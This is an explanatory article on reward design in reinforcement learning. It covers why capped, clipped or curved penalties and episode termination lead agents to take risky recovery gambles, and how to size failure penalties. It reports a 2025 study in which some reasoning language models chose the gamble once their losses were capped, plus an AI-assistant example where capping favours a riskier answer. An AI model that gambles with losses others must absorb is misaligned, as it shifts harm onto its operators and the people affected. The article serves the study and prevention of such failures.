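# Reward design and risky recovery in reinforcement learning: why penalised agents gamble, and how to prevent it

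## What is risky recovery, and when is it a fault of the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In a poor position, such a program occasionally attempts a risky recovery, a gamble that may restore its position but is worse for its designers than a safer action it could take.

Consider a delivery robot that is running late. It can keep to quiet streets and arrive late, or try to make up the time by cutting through a crowded market square. Suppose a late delivery costs the operator $10 in refunds. If the robot takes the square, it arrives on time eight times in ten and hits a pedestrian the other two, at an average cost of $100 per collision. The square therefore costs the operator $20 on average, so the operator would prefer the quiet streets. But suppose the designer has set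 the reward at 0 for an on-time delivery, −10 for a late one and −30 for any collision. The quiet streets then score −10 and the square scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−30) = −6 on average, so a robot that has learned to maximise its expected reward perfectly will go through the square.

### The vocabulary of reward

The program that steers the robot is the agent, and the streets, the pedestrians and the clock make up its environment. At each step the agent receives information about the current state (where it is, how late it is, how dense the crowd is), takes an action and receives a reward. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions.

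The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there under a given policy. Discounting gives the agent a reason to finish sooner, even without a penalty for lateness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the example of a task with a reward of 1.0 on completion. With γ = 0.99, finishing in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and finishing in 17 steps is worth 0.84.

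The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent's rewards count. Some tasks have a fixed horizon, while in others the discount factor γ sets a soft one. The overview's rule of thumb is that γ = 1 − 1/T gives a horizon of roughly T steps. At ten steps per second, γ = 0.95 therefore gives a horizon of about two seconds, and a collision ten seconds away keeps about 0.6 per cent of its weight (0.95 to the hundredth power). Even with a very large collision penalty, the robot may hardly respond until the collision is close.

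An episode is one run of the task. It ends when the agent enters a terminal or absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives no further reward. A completed delivery ends the robot's episode, and in many designs a crash does too. Nothing that happens after the crash changes the agent's return, but the operator still has to deal with an injured pedestrian and an insurer.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which the overview describes as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. An agent with this objective is risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks options by their average return and ignores the spread. It ranks a sure −6 and a lottery that averages −6 equally. However, this neutrality applies to reward, and extends to dollars, minutes or injuries if and only if the reward is a linear function of them, which it seldom is. *Emergent Risk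 Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy under an "ostensibly risk neutral" objective can still be risk-seeking when the agent has little left to lose and few steps to go.

### Convex and concave rewards

As an illustration, suppose an agent can choose between a certain outcome worth $40 to the designer and a gamble with an even chance of $0 or $70. The gamble is worse, since it averages $35, but whether the agent takes it depends on how the reward function converts dollars into points.

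| Reward for an outcome worth x | Sure $40 | Even chance of $0 or $70 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: x | 40 | 35 | sure thing |
| Convex: x²/100 | 16 | 24.5 | gamble |
| Concave: 10√x | 63.2 | 41.8 | sure thing |

A convex reward gets steeper as outcomes improve. Rising from $40 to $70 adds 33 points, while falling from $40 to nothing removes only 16, so an even bet between $70 and nothing looks better than keeping $40. Under the concave reward, the same rise adds about 20 points and the same fall removes 63.

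A convex reward makes the agent take a bad gamble only if the curvature outweighs what the gamble loses on average. If the better prize were $50 instead of $70, the convex reward would give the gamble an average of 12.5 points against 16 for the sure $40, so the agent would take the $40. A concave reward can also cause errors, by making the agent too cautious. An even chance of $0 or $90 averages $45, so the designer should prefer it to a sure $40, but the concave reward in the table gives the gamble only 47.4 points against 63.2.

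Whether an agent takes risks depends on the shape of the reward between the outcomes at stake. A reward can be convex over bad outcomes and concave over good ones, in which case the same policy will be careful from a good position and reckless from a poor one. Maximising one fixed reward function is enough to produce both behaviours, though an observer might attribute the difference to a change in temperament.

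(Usage varies here. Economists define risk-seeking by the convexity of a utility function. Jarne Ornia and colleagues apply the word to an agent that ranks actions by their good outcomes alone, however severe the bad ones are, and they point out that the two senses do not quite coincide.)

### Where the bend comes from

One source is a bounded penalty, which has a fixed maximum and so stops increasing once damage passes some point. The robot's −30 is bounded in this way, since it is the same for a bruised shin and a broken hip. Such caps have a long history in the field. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), a process that breaks any constraint goes straight to an absorbing state with a risk signal of 1, and further violations add nothing. The cap was defensible there because the constraints limited the probability of at least one violation,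 which a second violation does not affect.

A flat region is a range of outcomes over which the reward stays the same although the designer prefers some of them to others. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for arriving on time and nothing for arriving late, whether by 15 minutes or two hours. The quiet streets now always make it 15 minutes late, for a reward of 0. A shortcut gives it a one in ten chance of arriving on time and a nine in ten chance of getting stuck for two hours. The shortcut has the higher average reward, 1 point, even though its average delay is 108 minutes. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) describes a flat region in the Atari game Breakout, where losing gives a reward of zero, the same as an uneventful moment, so the reward doesn't indicate that the agent has lost. The paper subtracts a constant from the reward whenever an action leads to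 a terminal state. This distinguishes losing from idling, but a constant penalty is again bounded.

Every cap makes the reward flat beyond it, but a reward can also be flat without any penalty, as the on-time bonus is, or curve without being flat anywhere. A reward can curve in this way around a reference point, the level from which it counts outcomes as gains or losses. Suppose the robot loses the square root of the number of minutes it is late, so each further minute subtracts less than the one before. It can be 16 minutes late for certain (−4 points), or take an even chance of arriving on time (0) or 49 minutes late (−7). The gamble averages −3.5, so the robot prefers it, although it raises the average delay from 16 minutes to 24.5. If the minutes are instead counted from the robot's departure, an hour before the promised time, the certain arrival comes after 76 minutes and scores −8.72,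 while the gamble, at 60 or 109 minutes, averages −9.09. Moving the reference point has reversed the robot's preference, though the possible arrival times are the same. People's choices depend on the starting point in a similar way, which psychologists describe in prospect theory.

### Testing whether the reward is at fault

To check whether the reward is at fault, a designer can list the possible outcomes of each action available from the poor position, with each outcome's probability, the agent's reward and the designer's loss. The probability-weighted averages give each action's expected reward and expected loss. The reward is at fault if the risky action has both the higher expected reward and the higher expected loss. In the example of the robot at the market square, the reward is at fault because the square has a higher expected reward than the quiet streets (−6 against −10) but also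 a higher expected loss ($20 against $10).

A reward must get the relative sizes of the losses right as well as their order, because the sizes affect how it ranks gambles. The robot's reward orders the outcomes correctly, with on-time delivery best, late delivery worse and a collision worst. But it makes a collision only three times as bad as a late delivery, when in dollars a collision is ten times as bad. The rewards need not equal the dollar losses, though. Dividing every loss by ten and making it negative would give a reward of −1 for lateness and −10 for a collision, and this reward would rank every gamble as the operator does.

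Most of the difficulty lies in filling in the loss column honestly. It has to include losses that occur after the episode ends and reflect the designer's attitude to risk. For example, an operator who would be bankrupted by one lawsuit should count it as a larger loss than the bill itself. When a task takes many steps, the designer should compare the returns of whole courses of action, since a move that looks bad by itself may be the start of a sensible plan.

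Not every dash through the market square fails this test. Early in training, an agent has to try actions to find out which ones earn reward. A common training rule picks an action at random some fixed share of the time. If that share is one in ten and there are two routes, an agent that already rates the quiet streets higher will still take the square about one time in twenty. This exploration may be dangerous on a real street, but it should disappear when the designer switches off the random choices, whereas risky recovery should remain. An agent may also misjudge the odds, perhaps because it has crossed the square ten times and been lucky, so the test uses the true probabilities, as far as anyone knows them. If the rankings agree on the true odds and the trained agent gambles anyway, the problem is in the learning, and rewriting the penalty would be the wrong fix.

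Recovery is not itself a fault. A late robot that finds an empty side street and gains five minutes at no extra risk has done what the operator hoped for. The designer would also take some gambles. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends everyone forward, including the goalkeeper. It will concede a second goal more often than it equalises, but losing by two goals earns the same zero league points as losing by one, and a draw earns a point. If the club cares about league points, an agent trained on league points is right to attack this way. If goal difference might decide the title, a second goal would hurt the club in a way that league points don't measure, and the same attack could be risky recovery.

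### Gambling for resurrection

Economists had a name for this pattern well before reinforcement learning researchers studied it. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, use the phrase "gambling for resurrection" to describe how American savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, behaved in the 1980s. A surge in interest rates between 1979 and 1981 had wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices, and regulators let many insolvent thrifts stay open. Their owners had little or nothing left to lose. They kept the gains if a speculative investment paid off, while the federal deposit insurer, backed by taxpayers, covered the additional loss if it failed. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, had already described "endgame gambles" by failing thrifts in Ohio and Maryland. He wanted insurers to force weak institutions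 to raise new capital well before they approached insolvency and the gamble became attractive.

According to Romer and Weingast, the insurer's overseer asked Congress for $14–15 billion in late 1985, but the estimated bill was $50 billion when Congress legislated nearly two years later and $200 billion by 1989. They think the gambling may well account for much of this growth, though falling property prices and fraud contributed, and they mainly blame Congress for letting the gambling continue.

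Political scientists applied the idea to war. As Game Theory 101's *Gambling for Resurrection* explains, a leader who keeps fighting a losing war benefits if it unexpectedly turns around and otherwise suffers the fate he already faced. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treated this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on behalf of others whose interests differ from his own, and stressed how much more a head of state knows than the public. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) showed that leaders can have reason to gamble even without this information advantage. The leader in its model cares only about staying in office, which is worth 1 to him, while losing it is worth 0, and he is risk-neutral. He needs majority support to stay in office, and support rises as the outcome of the war improves. His chance of staying in office then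 follows an S-shaped curve, convex over bad outcomes and concave over good ones.

We can illustrate their formula with invented numbers. The war is scored from 0 to 1, and 200 people decide the leader's future, each supporting the leader with a probability equal to the score. A guaranteed score of 0.45 gives the leader about a 24 per cent chance of staying in office. A gamble with equal chances of scoring 0.35 or 0.50 is worse for the country on average, at 0.425, but raises the leader's chance to about 26 per cent. Their historical example is Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in early 1917, which its leaders made knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war.

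Banks may not generally behave as the theory predicts. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) examined distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 and found that they mostly reduced their risk by slowing their lending, issuing equity and cutting dividends. They did so to a similar extent in both periods, although the regulations differed considerably, so Ben-David and colleagues suggest that economic forces other than formal rules push managers towards caution. An incentive to gamble can therefore exist but be outweighed by stronger ones. This is less reassuring about an agent trained on reward alone, because any incentive for caution has to come from the reward, the horizon or the constraints that its designer chose.

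## Why does a cap on losses make gambling pay?

A cap on losses makes gambling profitable for an agent, much as deposit insurance did for the owners of insolvent thrifts. Suppose the agent has $1 and bets $10 on a fair coin. The bet itself gains nothing on average, but the agent ends up with $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50, because somebody else has to cover the $9 it can't pay.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) built their model around this asymmetry. They started from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options that pay random rewards. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) had added a budget to it, so that play stops when losses exhaust the budget, as when an investor goes broke or doctors halt a drug trial because too many patients are doing badly. The agent in that version has to learn the odds as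 it plays, so a few unlucky early choices can stop it before it has learned much.

In Riou and colleagues' version, each reward lies between −1 and 1, so a loss can exceed the remaining budget only slightly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues allow losses many times larger than the budget. Their agent also knows all the odds and plans perfectly, so it never gambles by mistake.

### A budget that cannot fall below zero

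The agent starts with a budget b. In each round it picks an action and receives a random reward R, which adds to the budget or reduces it. Play stops if the budget reaches zero. The budget can't become negative, so the agent's reward is effectively clipped to max(−b, R). With a budget of 10, a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10.

The value of having budget b is then

v(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) v(b′),

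where E stands for the average, b′ is the budget after this round, and the sum covers only values of b′ above zero. Jarne Ornia and colleagues label the average clipped reward "limited liability" and the sum "survival". The limited-liability term favours risk, since it ignores whatever part of a loss the budget can't cover. The survival term favours caution, since a ruined agent earns nothing in later rounds.

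In the paper's main example, an AI assistant is helping a person, and the budget represents that person's patience. The reward is 10 if the person is satisfied, 1 if neutral, −20 if dissatisfied and −100 if very dissatisfied. The assistant has one round left and a budget of 10.

| Assistant's action | Possible rewards | True average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
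| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | 10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is the best on average, but clipping turns both the −20 and the −100 into −10. The very detailed answer then looks better, because it fails half as often and each failure gets the same penalty.

### The coin game

The paper's simplest example is a three-round game that starts with a budget of $1. In each round, the agent chooses between a safe coin, which always pays $1, and a gamble, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The gamble averages $0, so an agent that had to pay its losses in full would never take it.

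We can find the best plan under the cap by working backwards from the last round, a method called backward induction. The values below are expected final budgets, including the starting dollar.

In the last round, an agent with budget b gets b + 1 from the safe coin. If b is at most 10, the gamble leaves it with b + 10 or nothing, an average of b/2 + 5, which is more than b + 1 when b is below 8. If b is more than 10, the agent can pay the full loss, so the gamble leaves it with an average of b, and the safe coin is better.

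In the second round, an agent that opened safely has $2, and playing safe and gambling are worth the same on average. If it plays safe again, it enters the last round with $3, where the gamble is worth 3/2 + 5 = $6.50. If it gambles, it has an even chance of reaching $12, which the safe coin then turns into $13, for an average of 13/2 = $6.50.

An agent that gambled in the first round and won has $11. Playing safe takes it to $12 and then $13. If it gambles again and wins, it has $21, and playing safe in the last round makes that $22. If it loses, it has $1, and gambling in the last round leaves it with $5.50 on average. The average of $22 and $5.50 is $13.75, which is more than $13, so it gambles again.

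The safe opening is therefore worth 6.5 in the first round. The gamble gives an even chance of reaching a position worth 13.75, so it is worth 6.875, and the agent chooses it.

For whoever covers the agent's losses, its plan is worse than three safe coins. If we count every loss in full, the plan leaves an average of $1.25, while the safe coins leave $4 (our arithmetic). The agent's own average is $6.875 because it excludes the average of $5.625 in losses that the agent doesn't pay.

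### Why the number of rounds matters

With ten rounds to play, the agent takes the safe coin first. If it gambled and won, it would have $11, and safe coins in the remaining nine rounds would bring it to $20. It has only an even chance of winning, so gambling first is worth $10 on average. Taking ten safe coins brings it from $1 to $11 for certain. If the gamble ruins the agent, it now loses nine rounds of reliable income as well as its dollar.

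The same backward induction gives the value of each opening for other lengths of game (our arithmetic).

| Rounds to play | Safe opening | Gamble first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.875 |
| 5 | 7.625 | 7.719 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 |

The gamble's advantage shrinks quickly once the game is longer than one round, and the safe opening is better in games of nine or more rounds. The two openings tie at the lengths between two and seven rounds that the table omits.

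A longer game may only postpone the gamble, however. If the agent starts a ten-round game with $3 instead of $1, its best plan is to play safe eight times, reach $11, and then gamble with two rounds left. At that point, as shown earlier, gambling is worth 13.75 and playing safe 13. The agent has enough to pay the $10 if it loses, but it would then have $1 and one round left, the position where the cap helps it most.

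Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, close enough to the end, the value of the remaining play falls as the budget rises, because the agent has more to lose. In the last round of the coin game, an agent with $1 can expect to gain $4.50, while one with $8 or more can expect to gain only $1.

How long the horizon must be depends on the problem. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer only once the horizon reaches a length between 100 and 200 rounds. The extra length needed is roughly proportional to the agent's value at its current budget divided by how much the safer action improves its chance of surviving. Planning over more rounds takes more computation, but a designer who shortens the horizon to reduce it, or who discounts later rewards heavily, may make the agent more willing to gamble even though the reward is unchanged.

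### When the agent is neutral, cautious or reckless

The paper's Lemma 1 shows that, for any number of remaining rounds, an agent whose budget is large enough picks the action with the highest average reward. A budget equal to the largest possible loss per round times the number of rounds left is always enough, because total losses can't exceed it. The required budget falls as the end approaches.

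Theorems 1 and 2 give conditions under which an agent is cautious. Under Theorem 1, an agent with a low budget picks the action most likely to get it through the next round if that action improves its chance of survival by at least (g + d)/v over the alternatives. Here g is the immediate reward it gives up by playing safe, v is the highest possible value of the later rounds, and d is the difference between their highest and lowest possible values. When many rounds remain, v is large. According to the paper, d need not grow as fast, because an agent can often escape a low budget in a few rounds and then play normally. In that case, even a small improvement in the chance of survival may justify a safe action with a low reward.

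By Theorem 2, the agent picks the action that gives it the best chance of surviving to the end of the game if the extra chance of survival, multiplied by the current budget, is at least as large as the upside it gives up. In the last round of the coin game, the safe coin raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points. Its upside is $1, while the gamble's is $5 (half of $10), so choosing the safe coin gives up $4. The condition therefore holds when half the budget is at least $4, which means a budget of at least $8, the same threshold as before.

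Theorem 3 gives a sufficient condition for recklessness. An action's "optimistic reward" is its expected reward with every bad outcome counted as zero. If every bad outcome would exhaust the budget, the agent picks the action with the highest optimistic reward, provided that its lead over the other actions is large enough to make up for the budget at risk and any loss of future value. In the last round there is no future value to lose, so the lead only has to match the budget. The gamble leads by 4 in the coin game, so the theorem guarantees that an agent with up to $4 will gamble, although the true threshold is $8.

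Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested a problem with ten randomly generated actions and rewards from −20 to 20, and again found gambling at short horizons and caution at long ones. These results all assume one resource, known odds and an agent that plans perfectly. A trained agent may miss the best plan, so the theorems describe what the reward encourages, but they aren't enough on their own to predict what a particular agent will do.

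### Why a heavier penalty may not help

In this model, making the bad outcome worse has no effect once the loss exceeds the budget, because max(−b, R) is then −b however large the loss is. An agent with $1 and one round left values the gamble at $5.50 whether a losing flip costs $10 or $1,000.

In the three-round game, raising the penalty from $10 to $1,000 can delay the gamble but doesn't remove it. An agent with $11 could pay a $10 loss but not a $1,000 one, so under the larger penalty it would play safe at $11. This reduces the value of gambling in the first round from 6.875 to 6.5, the same as playing safe in that round. But playing safe in all three rounds still yields only $4, so every plan worth 6.5 includes a gamble in some round (our arithmetic).

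The alternative in the paper's Proposition 1 is to reward the agent more for the outcomes of a different, safe action. With $1 and one round left, a bonus of more than $3.50 on the safe coin would make the agent choose it. The proof assumes that the two actions have disjoint outcomes, meaning that no outcome can result from both. A bonus for a shared outcome would make both actions more attractive.

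The assistant example has such a safe action. Asking for more detail is the only action that leaves the person neutral, so a large enough bonus for neutrality makes the assistant ask. A bonus for satisfaction would not help, because the very detailed answer satisfies people more often than the moderate one. The bonus can, and probably should, depend on the budget. If it applied at every budget, the assistant would keep asking for more detail even when the person had enough patience for a moderate answer.

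Jarne Ornia and colleagues claim that no bonus could guarantee safe behaviour at low budgets if the assistant were unable to ask for more detail. This seems slightly too strong. Only the moderate answer can leave the person dissatisfied without making them very dissatisfied, so a huge bonus for ordinary dissatisfaction would also draw the assistant away from the very detailed answer. But this would reward the assistant for leaving people dissatisfied, which few designers would want.

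The proposition also assumes that the designer can see the outcome and the budget but not the action. A designer who can see the action could reward the safe one directly. Penalties fail here only because the cap is part of the agent's objective. If the training reward subtracts the whole loss, a larger penalty does affect the agent's objective, so the size of the penalty matters.

### Language models in the coin game

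Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to five language models that were current in early 2025 and have since been superseded. They told each model that it was a rational player who wanted to maximise expected returns, and asked which coin it would pick first. Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers also asked these three to answer the three-round version quickly and intuitively.

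| Models | 10 rounds | 3 rounds, time to reason | 3 rounds, quick answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | safe | gamble | safe |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash (non-reasoning) | safe | safe | not tested |

The authors think that a model needs to reason at some length to exploit limited liability, so more capable models may gamble more when their losses are capped. But they warn that they did not aim for "statistically significant, quantitative results", and they leave a proper experiment to future work.

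The prompt also doesn't say whether a ruined player still owes the unpaid $9, so the difference between the two groups of models may partly reflect how they read the rules. In the printed answers, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated ruin as a final budget of zero in the three-round game, which makes the gamble correct. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that a loss would leave the player at −$9, and a player who owes that money should pick the safe coin. But in the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro charged the player the full $10 for a loss and valued the opening gamble at a gain of 4.5. The correct figure with the cap is 9, which is still below the 10 from playing safe, so it was still right to play safe.

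### Ending the episode at failure

Most training tasks have no explicit budget, but ending the episode at failure has a similar effect. For example, the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) estimates the return from each action and adjusts its estimate towards a target. On an ordinary step, the target is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the step ends the game, the target is r alone, so anything that would have happened afterwards counts as zero.

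Without a separate penalty, an agent that fails therefore loses only the rewards it would otherwise have gone on to earn. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per delivery and a crash ends its shift. A shortcut earns it an extra 0.5 points but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash. With 20 deliveries left, the robot would lose an average of 2 points to the risk of a crash, so it avoids the shortcut. With two deliveries left, it would lose an average of only 0.2 points, so it takes the shortcut, even though a crash could injure a pedestrian just as badly.

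Discounting limits this loss even when the task could go on forever. If the agent can earn at most 1 point per step, its future return is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 points for γ = 0.95 and 100 points for γ = 0.99. A crash can't reduce its return by more than that, however much damage it does. If the remaining rewards are negative, ending the episode increases the agent's return.

A designer can add a penalty to the final step, but some training set-ups cap each reward before the learning rule receives it. Without such a cap, the learning rule uses the full penalty.

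### Reward clipping in Atari agents

Mnih and colleagues introduced such a cap for practical reasons. They trained their network on seven Atari games with the same settings for each, although the games award points on very different scales. Across the full set of 57 games that researchers now use, maximum scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball (*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, 2023). During training, Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros alone. This kept the learning updates to a similar size and made it easier to use one learning rate for every game, but they acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

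Clipping can create the same kind of bad gamble as the budget. Suppose an agent can lose 1 point for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. The gamble loses 10 points on average, but after clipping it seems to lose only 0.1, so the agent takes it. With gains, the agent makes the opposite error and prefers a certain 1 point to a 10 per cent chance of 100, although the gamble is worth ten times as much on average. Clipping also turns a designer's penalty of −100 for a crash into −1.

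The cap applies to each reward, not to the total, so the agent still treats two small losses as worse than one. In the budget model, by contrast, the cap depends on how much the agent has left. A clipped agent misjudges large losses whether its position is good or poor.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, developed a way to train without clipping, called Pop-Art. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the learning targets, subtracts the mean from each target and divides by the standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. Unlike clipping, this shifting and rescaling leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged.

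Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Pop-Art with clipping on 57 Atari games, using an improved version of DQN. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost earns up to 1,600 points, but the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets. The agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt the ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a valuable mothership and move quickly to the next level, but it scored less in the long run than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. The researchers attributed this partly to a discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4 per cent and a mean improvement of 34 per cent across all games.

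These results show that clipping changes what agents do, but both examples involve rewards for success. Neither shows an agent gambling to avoid a loss, so the link from clipping to risky recovery rests on the arithmetic above.

Later work made training on unclipped rewards more practical. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent using Pop-Art learned all 57 games and reached a median of 101 per cent of human performance without clipping, against 110 per cent with it. The baseline agent, which lacked Pop-Art, barely reached 60 per cent with clipping and stayed close to zero on raw rewards. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards was by then a different one, which squashes large values with a curved function instead of cutting them off. A larger reward still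 counts for more under this method, but squashed returns, like any curved reward, can misrank gambles, so some of the distortion may remain.

Both clipping and its alternatives are still in use. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests Pop-Art with A2C, a standard learning algorithm, on a simple game called Catch. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored about 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. With rewards divided by 1,000, A2C stayed near the level of random play with or without Pop-Art.

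Clipping remains popular in Atari research partly because it works. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes its success to the design of the games, many of which suit a player who collects as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. The Atari agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still learn from rewards of −1, 0 and 1, though the paper reports their raw game scores, which can reveal a policy that does badly because of clipping but don't affect what the agent learns. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that a clipped agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. The same is true of losses, which matters more in a task where one failure can do a thousand times the damage of another.

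## How large must a failure penalty be?

If a failure penalty is not clipped or capped, its size determines how much risk the agent will accept. Any fixed penalty sets a probability of failure at which the agent is indifferent between acting and declining, whether or not the designer calculated it.

### The failure rate behind a penalty

Suppose an agent can act or decline. Acting earns S if it succeeds and −F if it fails, and it fails with probability q. Declining earns D for certain. The agent is indifferent when

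(1 − q)S − qF = D, which gives q = (S − D)/(S + F).

The agent acts if failure is less likely than this limit and declines if it is more likely. With the delivery robot's rewards (0 on time, −10 on the quiet streets and −30 for a collision), the limit is 10/30, or one in three. With the operator's losses of $10 and $100, it is only 10/100, or one in ten. The risk in the market square is one in five, which falls between these limits.

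A designer can also start from an acceptable failure rate, q, and calculate the penalty: F = (S − D)/q − S, where S is the reward for success and D is the reward for declining. If success earns 1 point and declining earns nothing, a limit of one failure in 100 requires a penalty of 99 points, and a limit of one in a million requires 999,999.

The robot accepts more risk as the safe option gets worse. If it is so late that the quiet streets score −20, it accepts a collision risk of up to about 67 per cent, and at −30 it accepts any risk short of certainty. The operator would also accept more risk in these cases, but only up to 20 and 30 per cent respectively (our arithmetic). A penalty that looks strict when the robot is on schedule may therefore be much too lenient when it is late.

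### Driving rewards and drunk teenagers

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to rewards that researchers had used to train self-driving cars, mostly in simulation. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely. For nine of those ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return from three drives: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking space.

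Under seven of the nine rewards, driving and crashing halfway had a higher return than staying parked, so those rewards favoured setting out even if the crash was certain.

The researchers then found the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. To convert p into kilometres per collision, they multiplied the trip length by p/(1 − p) + 0.5, where p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash and 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash.

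Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 50 points for a crash. A successful trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45, and staying parked scores 0. The car breaks even with 4.5 successful trips per halfway crash, or 45 + 5 = 50 kilometres per crash. At 1 point per kilometre, the break-even distance per crash, in kilometres, always equals the penalty. With a penalty below 5, crashing halfway would score better than staying parked (our arithmetic).

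For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported collisions among American drivers. Drivers aged 50 to 60 travel the furthest per collision, and those aged 16 to 17 travel the least far. The researchers also roughly estimated the risk for drunk 16- to 17-year-olds by multiplying the younger group's risk by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers and still score at least as well as a parked car.

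The comparison has some weaknesses. Police reports miss minor bumps that a simulator may count, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, to which Knox and colleagues say real-world standards shouldn't apply. Neither seems likely to explain a factor of 2,000. However, the test measures how much risk a reward permits, which may be far more than the trained car takes. Even a mild penalty gives the car reason to avoid a collision if it gives up little other reward by doing so. The leniency matters when avoiding a collision means giving up a lot of reward, for example when the car is running late.

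The penalties may have been so small because of how researchers chose them. Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards for eight papers. In all eight cases, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. A penalty chosen this way depends on what helps an unskilled agent learn, which has little to do with the harm a collision causes.

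### Driving rewards since 2021

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), simulated cars learn by driving among other cars that use the same policy. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and loses C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second and the maximum penalty (C = 1), a car loses 2 points for a collision, as many as it earns by reaching eight waypoints.

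If we ignore the smaller terms in the reward, a car that reaches more than eight waypoints per collision therefore does better than one that stays still. Even if the waypoints were a kilometre apart, a car could collide every 8 kilometres and still break even (our arithmetic). When C is at least 0.5, a collision also ends the car's run, so a competent car loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. This doesn't change the break-even point.

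*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also randomises each car's reward weights during training, then fixes them when the trained policy is used. This lets designers choose a more careful setting after training, though presumably only within the range the cars experienced. A car that collides stops where it is and becomes an obstacle for the others.

For lesser violations, *CaRL* (2025) multiplies the progress reward by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Driving 4 km/h over the speed limit halves the reward, and driving 8 km/h over removes it. The reward also halves if the car is too close in time to a predicted collision. These factors can reduce the progress reward to zero but not below, so on their own they never make driving score worse than standing still.

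Researchers have tried new ways of applying penalties, but the waypoint example suggests that a recent reward can still permit far more collisions than people would accept on a real road. These three papers are too few to show what is typical of the field.

### A sufficient penalty when a safe action exists

The indifference calculation requires the probability of failure, which a designer may not know. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) shows how to calculate a large enough penalty without knowing this probability, as long as failure follows a mistake within a known number of steps.

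In their model, an engineer lists the unsafe states, such as a collision. Other states are irrecoverable, meaning that they lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent does next. A car that is already too close to a pedestrian to brake in time is in an irrecoverable state. Once the agent reaches an unsafe state, it stays there and loses C points on every step forever. The agent always prefers a safe action to an unsafe one if

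C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and reaching an unsafe one.

The proof compares the best possible result of a mistake with the worst possible result of staying safe. After a mistake, the agent can earn at most r_max per step for H steps before it starts losing C per step, for a discounted total of at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ). If it stays safe, it earns at least r_min per step, for a discounted total of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The second bound is larger whenever C satisfies the condition.

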